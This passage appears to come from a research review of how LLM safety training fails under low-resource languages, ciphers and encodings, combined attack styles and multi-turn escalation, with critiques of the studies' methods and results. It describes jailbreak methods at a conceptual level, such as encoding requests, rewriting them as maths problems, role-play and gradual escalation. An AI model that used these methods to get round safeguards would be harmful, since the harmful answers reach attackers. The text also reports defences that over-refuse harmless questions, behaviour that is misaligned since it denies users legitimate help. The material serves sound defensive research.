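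Under jailbreaks, the closed models' results varied much more across languages. One attack combines instructions that discourage refusal with an added string of text. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 15.0% of HarmBench requests in English and 82.0% in Bengali, but only 5.0% in Turkish. Against Sonnet 4, it never succeeded in English but succeeded on 47.5% of requests in Swahili and 45.0% in Chinese, which is not a low-resource language. A developer who tested these models only on plain requests could easily conclude that the language gap had closed.

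The open models were often harder to jailbreak in low-resource languages. Another jailbreak restates the request as a logical formula, and on Llama 3.1 8B it succeeded 74.0% of the time in English and 30.5% in Bengali. Atil and colleagues suggest, much as Deng and colleagues did, that models interpret these jailbreaks better in languages they know well. Lemofouet and colleagues say this study found that low-resource languages remain more vulnerable to both jailbreaks, which does not match its results.

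Atil and colleagues also tried a defence that prompts the model to check its own answers. It removed most of GPT-4o's unsafe answers, but on the smaller Qwen2.5 7B it more than doubled the unsafe rate for plain requests in English. The languages that were less safe before the defence generally remained less safe.

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested twelve models on 45,216 prompts in twelve South Asian languages. Most of the prompts required the model to reply in JSON, a structured data format, and state whether it was refusing, complying or abstaining. This requirement made models refuse often. GPT-4o refused 65.4% of plain harmless tasks in JSON and none in free text. But it still complied with 50.8% of the prompts that wrapped a task in jailbreak wording, and two of the Llama models complied with 97.8%.

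The tasks inside those wrappers were harmless Wikipedia passages, however, so compliance did not produce anything dangerous. The near-100% "jailbreak" rates that Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report for free text mean only that models rarely refused a harmless task wrapped in suspicious wording. Their plainly harmful free-text requests are a more relevant test, and 12% to 21% of the answers to these, depending on the model, contained no recognisable refusal. But there were only 60 such requests, five per language, and a program looked for refusal phrases without checking whether an answer would help an attacker. The study supports the narrower claim that a required format can inflate refusals and make a model look safer than it is.

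Many people in South Asia type their languages in Latin letters or mix scripts. In the JSON tests, compliance with the wrapped tasks fell from 75.5% in native script to 41.6% in Latin letters, so a model's behaviour in one script is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Lemofouet and colleagues also cite bypass rates of 67% on GPT-3.5 and 40% on GPT-4 for requests that mix languages. A developer who only translates English examples into standard Hindi will cover neither Latin-letter typing nor mixed-language requests.

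Developers' reports on newer models are favourable but cover few low-resource languages. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a harmless response rate of 97.84% on single requests that violate the policy. It describes minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, none of which is low-resource by Deng and colleagues' measure. Subject mattered much more than language, since the model failed on over a quarter of the requests about illegal and controlled substances. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, also describes high harmless response rates on single requests, but an overall rate can be high even if the model does poorly in one language.

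The languages with the least text also tend to have the fewest safety tests. Lemofouet and colleagues found far fewer safety benchmarks for African languages than for languages from other regions, although a 2026 study has tested some African languages in multi-turn conversations.

### Did missing data cause these failures?

Most of this work measures failures without testing what causes them. Yong and colleagues say they show how the attack works but not why, since they could not see how OpenAI had trained GPT-4. Atil and colleagues compare languages, models and attacks without varying the safety data, as do Pattnayak and Chowdhuri. The tests reported in the Mythos Preview system card don't vary it either. A higher failure rate in Bengali could arise because Bengali was missing from the safety data or because the model learned less Bengali in pretraining.

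Self-Defence comes closer because it changes the training data and measures the effect. But it lacks the most useful control, a model fine-tuned on the same number of safety examples, all in English. Without that control, we can't tell whether the Bengali examples made ChatGPT refuse more in Bengali or any safety examples would have done so.

Deng and colleagues also tested SeaLLM-v2, an open model tuned for Southeast Asian languages. Its unsafe rates were 2.9% in Vietnamese, 4.4% in Thai and 6.0% in Javanese, all lower than ChatGPT's. In Bengali and Swahili, which its developers had not targeted, the rates were 26.0% and 30.5%. Deng and colleagues read this as evidence for safety tuning in each language. But SeaLLM-v2 had also received extra pretraining in Vietnamese, Thai and Javanese, and over half of its answers in Bengali and Swahili were invalid, so a better grasp of those three languages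 could explain much of the difference.

Pretraining may be the larger constraint. Lemofouet and colleagues report that Shen and colleagues (2024) found safety training mainly improved safety in languages that were already well represented in pretraining. If that holds generally, a developer could generate thousands of good Zulu refusals and gain little, because the model's Zulu is too weak for it to learn much from them.

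There is also evidence that refusal can carry over between languages without examples in each. The review cites work that found a shared internal direction for refusal, meaning that similar patterns of activation accompany refusal whichever language the request is in. Similarly, Guan and colleagues found that their o1-mini resisted non-English attacks about as well when its safety data was entirely in English. Missing data is therefore a more plausible explanation for the models of 2023 and for small open models than for recent closed ones, though nobody has isolated its effect even in the 2023 and small open models.

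The evidence that the generator causes the problem is even weaker. None of these studies examined data generated from a written policy and found a language missing. The models of 2023 were also trained largely on human feedback, which can omit Zulu just as easily.

### Can translated English requests stand in for local harms?

Translated safety data covers only the harms described in the English requests. This works for a request to build a bomb, which is dangerous everywhere, but it misses harms that nobody thought to write about in English. Lemofouet and colleagues give an example in Hausa, a West African language, where OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b presented toxic local products as safe for people. A dataset translated from English would be unlikely to mention those products. The review also cites work showing that harms that combine several elements often change meaning in translation,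 so safety systems miss them.

Two projects in the review suggest that locally adapted data works better than translated data, at least for guard classifiers. For CultureGuard, a language model generated culturally adapted examples, a safety classifier filtered them and native speakers checked them. On non-English tests, a guard trained on 386,000 examples in nine languages outperformed models trained on translated English data. LionGuard 2, a classifier for Singapore, was built with local categories of harm and text in Singlish, the local form of English, often mixed with other languages. Adding naively translated data made the classifier worse.

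CultureGuard's data came from a generator, so generators can write about local harms if they are instructed to and someone who knows the culture checks the output. Local harms may be missing from other training data because the policy omits them. If a policy lists only harms its writers know, nothing in it prompts the generator to write about a poisonous product sold in northern Nigeria, in English or in Hausa. Some researchers have begun to work from local rules instead. According to the review, ML-Bench bases its safety tests in 14 languages on regional regulations, and UbuntuGuard is the first benchmark built on policies for African languages.

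Translation is still useful for detecting harm. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a comparison in which translating text into English before classifying it worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. That comparison concerned toxic language, much of which is still recognisable in English. The same system could miss a recommendation for a toxic product, since the translation may read as ordinary advice to anyone who does not know the product.

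## Why do encoded and unusually formatted requests get past safety training?

A user can disguise a harmful request while keeping it in the same language. They can write it in a cipher or a standard text encoding, change some of its letters, or ask for an answer in an unusual format.

A disguise only works if the model can see through it. For any one form, let *c* be the probability that the model understands a request well enough to carry it out, and let *r* be the probability that it refuses a request it has understood. With one attempt per request,

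attack success rate = c(1 − r)

If a model can read only 5% of the requests in some cipher, the attack success rate on that cipher can't exceed 5%, even if the model never refuses. If a later model reads 95% of them and refuses half of what it reads, the rate rises to 47.5%, so the later model is much easier to attack even though it is better at refusing.

Encoded requests are easier to generate than requests in Zulu. A short program can put an English request into a standard cipher without errors, so the generator doesn't need to know the cipher. But the developer still has to think of running the program, because a generator working from a policy will probably write ordinary sentences. Test sets can be just as uniform. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) point out in *SORRY-Bench* that every request in AdvBench is phrased as an instruction, so it lacks even plain questions.

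### The experiments of 2023

In the best-known measurements, Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests. Half were the examples OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-4, and the rest came from the crowdworker attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected, so developers had already used such requests to improve their models. Wei's team presented each request in 30 ways, including an unchanged control. They labelled every response by hand as an on-topic answer, a refusal or unclear, but did not grade the quality of the answers.

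The table shows the share of the 32 requests that each model answered. For classes with several attacks, it gives the lowest and highest rates.

| Class of attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| Letters altered or substituted | 9–16% | 0–6% |
| Standard computer encoding | 6–34% | 0–38% |
| Harmful request hidden among unrelated ones | 44% | 47% |
| Answer requested as an article or poem | 12–50% | 0–12% |
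| Wording that discourages refusal | 22–34% | 0–25% |
| Role-play | 0–75% | 0–9% |
| Several techniques combined | 56–94% | 66–84% |
| Best attack for each request | 100% | 100% |

Comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 shows the effect of reading ability. With the most effective use of the computer encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3% of the requests, refused 6%, and gave unclear responses to the rest. GPT-4 answered 34% and refused 66%. If we count unclear responses as failures to understand, both models refused about two thirds of the requests they understood, and GPT-4 answered more requests only because it understood more of them. However, the refusal rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo is based on only three requests, so the comparison illustrates the effect more than it measures it.

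The weaker model wasn't safer overall. It answered 97% of the requests under one role-play attack, compared with 75% for GPT-4, and for every request at least one attack worked on each model. Greater ability shifted the vulnerabilities towards attacks that take more skill to follow.

Role-play attacks almost always failed on Claude v1.3, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. It even refused a harmless test question posed in a role-play. But for every request, at least one of the other attacks worked.

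Combined attacks succeeded most often. The simplest one combined the computer encoding with two kinds of wording that discourage refusal, so it used both mismatched generalisation and competing objectives. GPT-4 answered 56% of the requests in this form, compared with 22% to 34% for the three parts used alone. This may be no better than trying the three parts one after another, which would have succeeded on about 61% of requests if their successes were independent. On Claude, the same calculation gives about 48%, and the combined attack achieved 66%. The clearer gain on GPT-4 came from adding further constraints on style and format, which raised the rate to 94%.

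Since 32 requests is a small sample, Wei and colleagues repeated the strongest attacks on 317 new ones, which they did not look at while designing the attacks. GPT-4 wrote the new requests, and the researchers kept only those that both GPT-4 and Claude refused in plain form. The two best combined attacks succeeded on 86% and 93% of these requests with GPT-4, and on 89% and 87% with Claude, so the attacks had not been tuned to the original 32.

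Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, focused on ciphers and encodings. Their framework, CipherChat, covered 11 areas of harm with 199 requests in each. With the most effective encoding for English, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unsafe answers 23.7% of the time and GPT-4 did so 72.1% of the time. For Chinese, the rates were 17.4% and 45.2%. Human reviewers found that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no sensible answers in three of the four English ciphers and encodings, while GPT-4 usually gave sensible answers in three of the four.

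This fits the idea that models become more vulnerable as they get better at reading encoded text, but the ciphers don't fully explain the result. The prompts also gave the model a role and showed it examples of unsafe answers. When Yuan and colleagues kept the role and the examples but wrote everything in plain language, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers about as often as it did with ciphers. The examples on their own had almost no effect. Much of the result may therefore come from the role-play, so training on enciphered requests would not necessarily have prevented the unsafe answers.

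### Do newer models read more, and do they refuse what they read?

Models have clearly become better at reading unfamiliar encodings. Yuan and colleagues found in 2023 that attacks did not work when they used ciphers the researchers had made up, which could not have appeared in the pretraining data. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (October 2024) described an attack that teaches a model a newly invented encoding within the conversation, and it succeeded more often on stronger models. Developers cannot put that particular encoding into the training data beforehand. At best, they can include many invented encodings and hope the model learns to refuse harmful requests in any code.

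SORRY-Bench also found that the effect of encoding differs between models. Xie and colleagues wrote 440 requests on 44 topics and rewrote each in 20 styles, including four ciphers or encodings. In seven of the eight models they tested in these styles, encoding lowered the share of requests fulfilled by roughly 15 to 68 percentage points, mostly because the models replied with nonsense. The eighth model, GPT-4o, fulfilled 30% of the plain requests, and its rate rose by 12 and 16 points on two of the encodings and fell by 20 and 30 points on the other two.

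For a while, attackers who encoded their requests got worse answers, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. At Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* by applying 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, to multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% with maximum reasoning. On one set of questions they examined more closely, Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The questions tested scientific knowledge rather than willingness to help with harm, so the results are about *c* and the quality of the answers, and don't show whether *r* has kept up.

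Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering that question in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They tested several models, including three recent closed ones, on the 20 SORRY-Bench styles. The table gives the share of requests fulfilled. A developer might reasonably allow some of the topics, such as legal advice, so not every fulfilled request counted in the plain rates is a failure.

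| Model | Plain | Ciphers and encodings | Other languages | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 4.7% | 9.8% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2% | 0.8% | 9.1% | 45.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 0.8% | 7.1% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1% | 1.4% | 18.3% | 82.8% |

The low scores on ordinary ciphers may understate how often models give harmful answers, because the scoring program decodes every response before a judge sees it, on the assumption that the model answered in the cipher. If a model read the request and gave a harmful answer in plain English, the program would turn the answer into noise and the judge would count it as safe. Latif and colleagues acknowledge that a low rate here does not establish refusal. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the very small open model in the last row, fulfilled most of the persuasive requests and probably scored low on ciphers because it couldn't read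 them.

The o1-mini experiment by Guan and colleagues offers better evidence for optimism, because a model trained without encoded safety data still resisted encoded attacks. The two Claude models in the table now seem more vulnerable to persuasion than to encoding. Persuasion depends on what the request argues, and a cipher doesn't change that.

### How can one model refuse too much and too little?

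An attack success rate counts only harmful answers, so it doesn't show whether a model refuses everything in an odd format. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (June 2025), Maskey, Dras and Naseem scored these two failures separately. They had five models from 2024 decode text in nine ciphers and encodings. Some texts were harmless, some were harmful requests, and some were the opening words of harmful answers.

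When a user asks only for decoding and the hidden text is a harmful request, decoding it gives the user a question but no help answering it, so Maskey and colleagues count a refusal as over-refusal. Such a refusal suggests that the model reacted to the text before working out the task. If the hidden text is instead a harmful answer, the model would be writing the harmful text itself by decoding it, so it should not decode it.

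Claude 3.5 Sonnet could read three of the ciphers well. On those, it recovered 95% of the harmless texts exactly, 61% of the harmful requests and 68% of the harmful answers. It therefore seems to have declined many decoding tasks that it could have completed safely, while still writing out about two thirds of the harmful answers. GPT-4o could read two of the ciphers well. On those, it recovered 88% of the harmless texts, 81% of the harmful requests and 92% of the harmful answers, so it refused little and showed no sign of holding back harmful text.

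Both failures can occur in one model if its refusals depend on what the input looks like rather than on what the finished answer would let someone do. An alarming word may set off a refusal partway through the decoding, before the model has considered what the user wants. With another text, the model may treat decoding as a mechanical task and finish it without assessing what it has written.

These figures need some care because the drop in exact matches includes decoding errors as well as refusals, and the harmless texts differed from the harmful ones in length and style. The harmful answers were also short opening lines with little usable information. The pattern still matters for synthetic data, because a developer who adds only harmful encoded requests paired with refusals may teach the model to refuse anything encoded. The data also needs harmless encoded tasks that the model should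 complete, much as the WildTeaming data needed harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

Maskey and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with Llama Guard, an open guard classifier. When the classifier checked only the encoded input, GPT-4o still recovered 48% of the harmful answers across four ciphers, compared with 47% without the classifier. This fits a 2023 warning from Wei and colleagues that a filter can't flag text it can't read. When the classifier checked the output, the figure fell to 12%, because GPT-4o had already decoded the text into English. If the user had asked for an encoded answer, the classifier would probably have had the same trouble with the output. Checking the output also made GPT-4o much less likely to decode harmful requests, which counts as over-refusal in this test.

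### Surface formatting and deeper rewriting

Developers can use a program to add encodings to existing requests, which is convenient but may give a false sense of coverage. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) compared two ways of giving a harmful request a mathematical form. In one, a program added notation and left the original wording largely intact. In the other, a language model rewrote the request as an actual mathematical problem.

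In tests of four models with 159 requests from HarmBench, the average attack success rate was 8.0% for plain requests, 11.0% with added notation and 56.2% after rewriting. Across all eight models in the study, the rate was 10.0% for plain requests and 46.3% after rewriting. GPT-5 was more resistant, but its rate still rose from 2.5% to between 13.2% and 32.1%, depending on the branch of mathematics.

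Adding mathematical symbols to requests had little effect by itself, but rewriting the requests worked. A developer who generated safety data only by adding symbols to old requests would miss the rewritten version. A generator can produce that version, since Zhang and colleagues did the rewriting with GPT-4.1 mini, which is not an especially powerful model. The rewritten requests also came with different instructions about how to respond, which may account for some of the difference in effect.

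### Why doesn't covering each format separately cover them together?

A dataset could include encoded requests, role-plays and requests for structured output, yet contain no request that uses two of these at once. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested whether techniques that a model resists individually succeed when combined. They attacked gpt-oss-20b with 70 requests, ten in each of seven categories of harm. Their attack combined an unusual layout, an assigned role and an extra task for the model to perform alongside its answer.

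The layout alone had an attack success rate of 14.3%. Adding the extra task raised the rate to 71.4%, and adding the role as well left it unchanged. The role and the extra task without the layout had a rate of 42.9%.

The evidence is weak because the effective sample seems to be seven, not 70. The two main rates are exactly 1/7 and 5/7, and the breakdown counts the categories in which an attack succeeded. With so small a sample, the 95% confidence intervals for the layout alone (about 3% to 51%) and the full combination (about 36% to 92%) overlap. Shida and colleagues also give a separate result for only one of the three elements, so we can't tell whether the model resisted the other two. They attribute the effect to an overload of the model's reasoning about safety, but they didn't test that explanation. The 317-request experiment by Wei and colleagues is much better evidence that combined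 attacks work, although it tested models that are now more than three years old.

If combinations do need their own examples, the number to cover grows quickly. With *n* transformations, the number of unordered pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

The 20 styles in SORRY-Bench therefore give 190 pairs, 1,140 sets of three, and over a million combinations of all sizes. If order matters, as it can when one of the styles is an encoding, the pairs double to 380. Some pairs make little sense, such as translating one request fully into two languages. Excluding pairs from the same family of styles, such as two languages or two ciphers, reduces the 190 to 149.

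A developer could cover every pair of the 20 styles. If each of 200,000 requests were given a random pair, each pair would appear about 1,050 times. With random sets of three, each set would appear about 175 times, and with sets of five, only about 13 times. The list of styles also has no natural end, and a list of 100 would give 4,950 pairs.

Whether a developer needs examples of every combination depends on how well refusal carries over from the individual parts to the combination. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Shida and colleagues could measure this, because they did not vary the safety data. The WildTeaming experiment suggests that a sample of combinations may be enough. Its training examples could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible mixtures of tactics, but the trained model refused nearly all the test jailbreaks made by the same process.

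## Why do requests spread over several turns get past safety training?

Developers often train refusal on single-turn conversations, as Li, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. A model trained on such examples learns to assess the latest message. In a longer conversation, a user can approach a forbidden answer in small steps without any single message breaking the policy.

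For example, a quiz assistant's policy might allow hints but forbid giving away the answer, which is one of 1,000 animals. The user asks only yes-or-no questions, such as whether the animal is a mammal or lives in Africa. A well-chosen question rules out half of the remaining animals, so ten questions are enough (2¹⁰ = 1,024). A judge that reads one reply at a time would pass all ten because each is a permitted hint, even though together they give away the answer.

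The label "breaks the policy" therefore applies to the whole conversation, which makes a training example harder to write because someone has to decide at which turn the assistant should refuse. Refusing the second question turns away ordinary players who want a hint, but refusing only after the tenth is too late. A policy that sorts requests by subject gives little guidance on which turn to choose.

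The generator also has to know from the first message where the conversation is going, and fit each later message to the assistant's previous answer. If it writes both sides in advance, the assistant's answers are only guesses about what the trained model would have said. Some evidence suggests that responding to the model's actual answers matters. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated multi-turn attacks under equal conditions. The two that write each message after seeing the previous answer, Crescendo and X-Teaming, had higher success rates on all four models than the three that plan their messages beforehand. Replacing only Crescendo's message writer with one from another attack also lowered its success rate considerably.

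Some multi-turn attacks end with an openly harmful request, but only after earlier turns have led the model to accept a role or framing that makes refusal less likely. Each extra turn also gives the attacker another chance to succeed. Better training conversations should help with gradual requests and misleading context, but if the attacker's advantage comes from extra chances, the developer mainly needs a model that fails less often on each attempt.

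### Expert testers against four defences

Li and colleagues, mostly at the data company Scale AI, had experienced testers attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024. The testers worked through a chat interface and tried to get answers to 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Each tester had 30 minutes per request and could send as many messages as they liked. Up to three people could try the same request, each starting from scratch. A human reviewer and then GPT-4o had to confirm each success.

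For comparison, the researchers ran six automated single-turn attacks against three of the defences. In the last column of the table, a request counts as answered if any of the attacks succeeded.

| Defence | Human testers, several turns | Automated attacks, one turn |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (from the original CYGNET paper) |

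RR, LAT and CYGNET work on the model's internal activations. DERTA is closer to ordinary safety training, since it teaches the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. DERTA did worst against both kinds of attack, so learning to stop partway through an answer did not protect the model against requests spread over several turns.

The human attacks were multi-turn and the automated ones were single-turn, so the comparison changes both the type of attacker and the number of turns. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates directly, and suggest that future work could limit human testers to one turn. Of the successful HarmBench attacks, 91.6% took more than one turn, but the testers had no reason to keep to one, so we don't know how many needed the extra turns.

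The study more firmly supports a narrower claim, that a low success rate for automated attacks is a poor guide to how well a defence will hold up against people. CYGNET looked safer than RR under automated attack, but human testers broke it more often. Some testers complained that the defended models refused harmless questions. One said that RR could start producing gibberish during an ordinary question about what doctors do, because a word such as "disease" triggered it. A defence that reacts to individual words can refuse too much and still miss a request that builds up slowly.

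The researchers released 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 messages, as the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset (MHJ). They removed sensitive material and all of the models' answers.

### The same conversations in four African languages

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, used MHJ to test whether several turns and a low-resource language are more dangerous together. They used Google Translate to translate MHJ's messages and single requests from Deng and colleagues' MultiJail dataset into Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. To check quality, they translated everything back into English and kept only the texts closest to the originals, which left 55 conversations and 47 single requests.

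Marx and Dunaiski tested seven commercial models, all from 2024 or early 2025 and now old. Translating single requests rarely produced harmful answers. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave them more than 10% of the time in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Marx and Dunaiski describe this as a steep fall from 2023, when they say GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers 83.5% of the time in Swahili. However, Deng and colleagues measured a rate of 7.9% for plain Swahili requests, so there was much less room for improvement than the 83.5% figure suggests.

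The MHJ conversations were far more successful. The rate of harmful responses ranged from 52.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% for GPT-4o-mini in English, from 60.0% to 78.2% in Afrikaans, and from 41.8% to 70.9% in Kiswahili. These attacks worked even though the program sent the user messages in their original order, whatever the model had replied.

But the extra turns do not explain the whole difference between the two datasets. MHJ contains only conversations in which an expert had already jailbroken a model, often with role-play, obfuscation or a demand for an unusual format, while MultiJail's requests were not selected this way. A fairer control would have put the same tactics into single messages and translated them.

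The rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu were lower, and the models gave more unrelated or nonsensical answers in those languages. To test whether poor translation was the reason, Marx and Dunaiski had native speakers correct the first message and continue the conversation themselves, adapting to the model's replies. The average rate across three models rose from 49.1% to 61.7% in isiZulu and from 45.7% to 58.0% in isiXhosa. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor.

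Their own English results count against this conclusion. English needed no translation, yet the rate rose from 72.7% to 88.1% when people took over, a larger gain than in isiZulu or isiXhosa. People's ability to respond to the model's answers could therefore explain much of the increase in every language. The samples were also small, with about ten human conversations per model in isiZulu and isiXhosa. The people who conducted the conversations also decided when one had become harmful.

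### More turns or more attempts?

A sceptic could say that a five-turn attack does better than a one-turn attack mainly because the attacker has five tries. *AutoAdv* is a good case to check. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 35% for single-turn attacks and 86% for attacks with five turns, and attributes the improvement to gradual steering and feedback from the model's answers. If each attempt had an independent 35% chance of success, five attempts would succeed at least once with probability

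1 − (1 − 0.35)⁵ ≈ 88%

So repeated attempts alone could produce the whole improvement. But real attempts are not fully independent, so five single-turn attempts would probably succeed less than 88% of the time. Gradual steering may therefore have contributed something, but the two published rates are not enough to determine how much.

Other results are harder to explain by more attempts alone. In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built an automated attack from several language models. One invents a persona and plans a route from a neutral topic to the harmful one, and another writes the messages. A third scores every answer from 1 to 5, and a fourth can rewrite a message if the score falls. In one experiment, with ten plans per request and the rewriting switched off, the attack success rate was 19.5% with two turns and 92.7% with eight. If the extra turns had only added independent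 attempts, eight turns would have given 1 − (1 − 0.195)⁴, or about 58%.

The published rates in this experiment are all multiples of 1/41, so the test set probably contained only 41 requests. Another run with seven turns scored 70.7%, and it is hard to believe that one more turn made a difference of 22 percentage points. Still, 70.7% is above the 53% that the same calculation gives for seven turns. The number of attempts also mattered, since using 40 plans instead of ten raised the seven-turn rate to 97.6%.

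Comparing single-turn and multi-turn versions of the same attack also counts against the sceptical view. In a short post on the forum LessWrong, George Ingebretsen describes a study he worked on in which splitting a single-turn attack into several messages changed which models and guardrails were vulnerable. Robustness to either version did not imply robustness to the other. If turns were only extra attempts, a model that resisted the multi-turn version should also have resisted the single-turn one.

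*MultiBreak* (2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same harmful requests, with one attempt at each, and finds that the multi-turn attacks exposed more failures. Repeated restarts can't explain the difference, but a conversation still contains several messages. A separate system wrote the single-turn attacks, so the difference may also partly reflect how well the attacks were written. *MultiBreak* also reports gains for six-turn conversations in the categories where single-turn attacks had done worst. Choosing those categories exaggerates the advantage, because single-turn attacks will have done badly in some of them by chance.

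Zhang and colleagues show how much an attack's success rate can change with the number of tries it gets and the way success is judged. They first ran each of the five multi-turn attacks with its original settings, allowing up to 50 exchanges with the target model. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Finally, they counted a success only if three judges agreed. The table shows the success rates on GPT-5.

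| Attack | Original budget and judge | Limited budget | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |

CoA fell from the most successful attack to the third most successful. FITD lost little when its budget shrank, but most of its successes disappeared when the other judges had to agree. Under the strictest conditions, no attack succeeded on much more than a quarter of the requests, although Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% against the older GPT-4o under the same conditions. The comparison includes only multi-turn attacks, so it shows that budgets matter but not how much spreading a request over several turns helps.

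These results are not an upper limit for GPT-5 either, since a real attacker would not stop after ten exchanges. Zhang and colleagues also combined parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming into a new attack that beat both on 19 of 21 models. For closed models, the results may reflect separate classifiers and filters as well as the model's training. The harmless response rates quoted earlier from Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 5 are for single requests, so they don't measure how those models behave in an escalating conversation.

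A fair test of whether spreading a request over several turns helps, beyond giving the attacker more attempts, would use the same harmful requests, target model and attacker for multi-turn and single-turn attacks. It would also allow the same total number of messages, comparing one five-turn conversation with five separate single-turn attempts. The attacker should be able to read each refusal before writing the next single-turn attempt, since otherwise only the multi-turn attack benefits from feedback.

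A fair comparison also requires the judge to grade the same number of answers for each kind of attack. Suppose it wrongly marks 2% of safe answers as harmful. If it grades one answer per request, the false success rate is 2%, but if it grades all five answers in a conversation and counts the attack as a success when any is marked harmful, the rate is about 10% (1 − 0.98⁵). *M2S* (2025) notes that single-turn attacks are cheap and fast to run in large numbers, while multi-turn attacks by people take a lot of skilled labour. An attacker with a fixed budget could afford many more single-turn attempts, so a comparison at equal cost might favour single-turn attacks even if a comparison at equal numbers of messages did not.

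### Training on generated conversations

If a lack of multi-turn conversations in the training data is part of the problem, developers can generate some. SafeMTData, an early multi-turn safety dataset from 2024, came from the same team that built the ActorAttack attack and, later, ActorBreaker. Its conversations average about five turns.

Rahman and colleagues then used X-Teaming to make XGuard-Train, which they describe as 20 times larger. They generated 30,000 attack conversations from 10,000 plain harmful requests in the WildTeaming data. When an attack succeeded, they replaced the harmful answer with a refusal but kept the harmless-looking turns before it, so the example shows how such a conversation develops and where the model should stop.

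To test the two datasets, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on ordinary instruction data, either alone, mixed with SafeMTData, or mixed with 14,000 of the XGuard-Train conversations. They then attacked the models with both X-Teaming and ActorAttack. This tested each dataset against the attack system used to create its conversations and against the other system. The table gives the attack success rates.

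| Model and safety data | X-Teaming | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none added | 80.5% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SafeMTData | 49.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, XGuard-Train | 22.6% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none added | 79.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SafeMTData | 77.4% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, XGuard-Train | 40.9% | 18.2% |

On both models, each dataset protected best against the attack used to create it. Protection against the other attack varied by model. XGuard-Train more than halved ActorAttack's success rate on Llama but lowered it by only three percentage points on Qwen. SafeMTData gave Llama some protection against X-Teaming but Qwen almost none.

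In a separate test on the older Llama 3 8B, Crescendo succeeded 12.0% of the time against the model trained on SafeMTData, compared with 60.0% against the original model. But X-Teaming still succeeded 91.8% of the time, slightly more often than against the original. A developer who had tested the trained model only with ActorAttack and Crescendo would have thought its weakness to multi-turn attacks was nearly fixed.

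The larger dataset's advantage could come from its size or from the variety of its conversations. Rahman and colleagues measured X-Teaming's plans as much more varied than ActorAttack's, but the XGuard-Train models were also trained on roughly nine times as many safety conversations. But variety may not require a long list of named strategies. Zhang and colleagues found that over repeated runs, Crescendo, which follows one fixed strategy but samples its messages with some randomness, eventually did about as well as X-Teaming, which used a different strategy each time.

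These results also depend on how much the attacker searches. The lower rates for Llama in the table appear to come from X-Teaming's ordinary settings. With 50 plans per request, up to ten turns and more rewriting, the attack succeeded 52.2% of the time on the model trained on XGuard-Train and 93.7% of the time on the one trained on SafeMTData.

There is reasonable evidence that some of the original failures happened because the safety training data lacked multi-turn conversations. Adding them greatly reduced the success of at least one kind of multi-turn attack, while the base model and ordinary data stayed the same. The experiment did not include the most useful control, a model trained on an equal number of single-turn refusals. However, XGuard-Train hardly changed the success rate of single-turn jailbreaks in another test set, WildGuard. The rate fell from 25.8% to 23.7% on Llama and rose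 from 27.3% to 28.8% on Qwen. If the new data had simply made the models more inclined to refuse, single-turn jailbreaks should have become less successful too.

Training on generated conversations can also damage a model's other abilities. SafeMTData cut Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70% to 33%, while XGuard-Train cut it to 63%. Both datasets focus on attacks, so a developer would also need harmless look-alikes, as with the WildTeaming data. These would be conversations that mention a suspicious profession or a film plot but never turn harmful.

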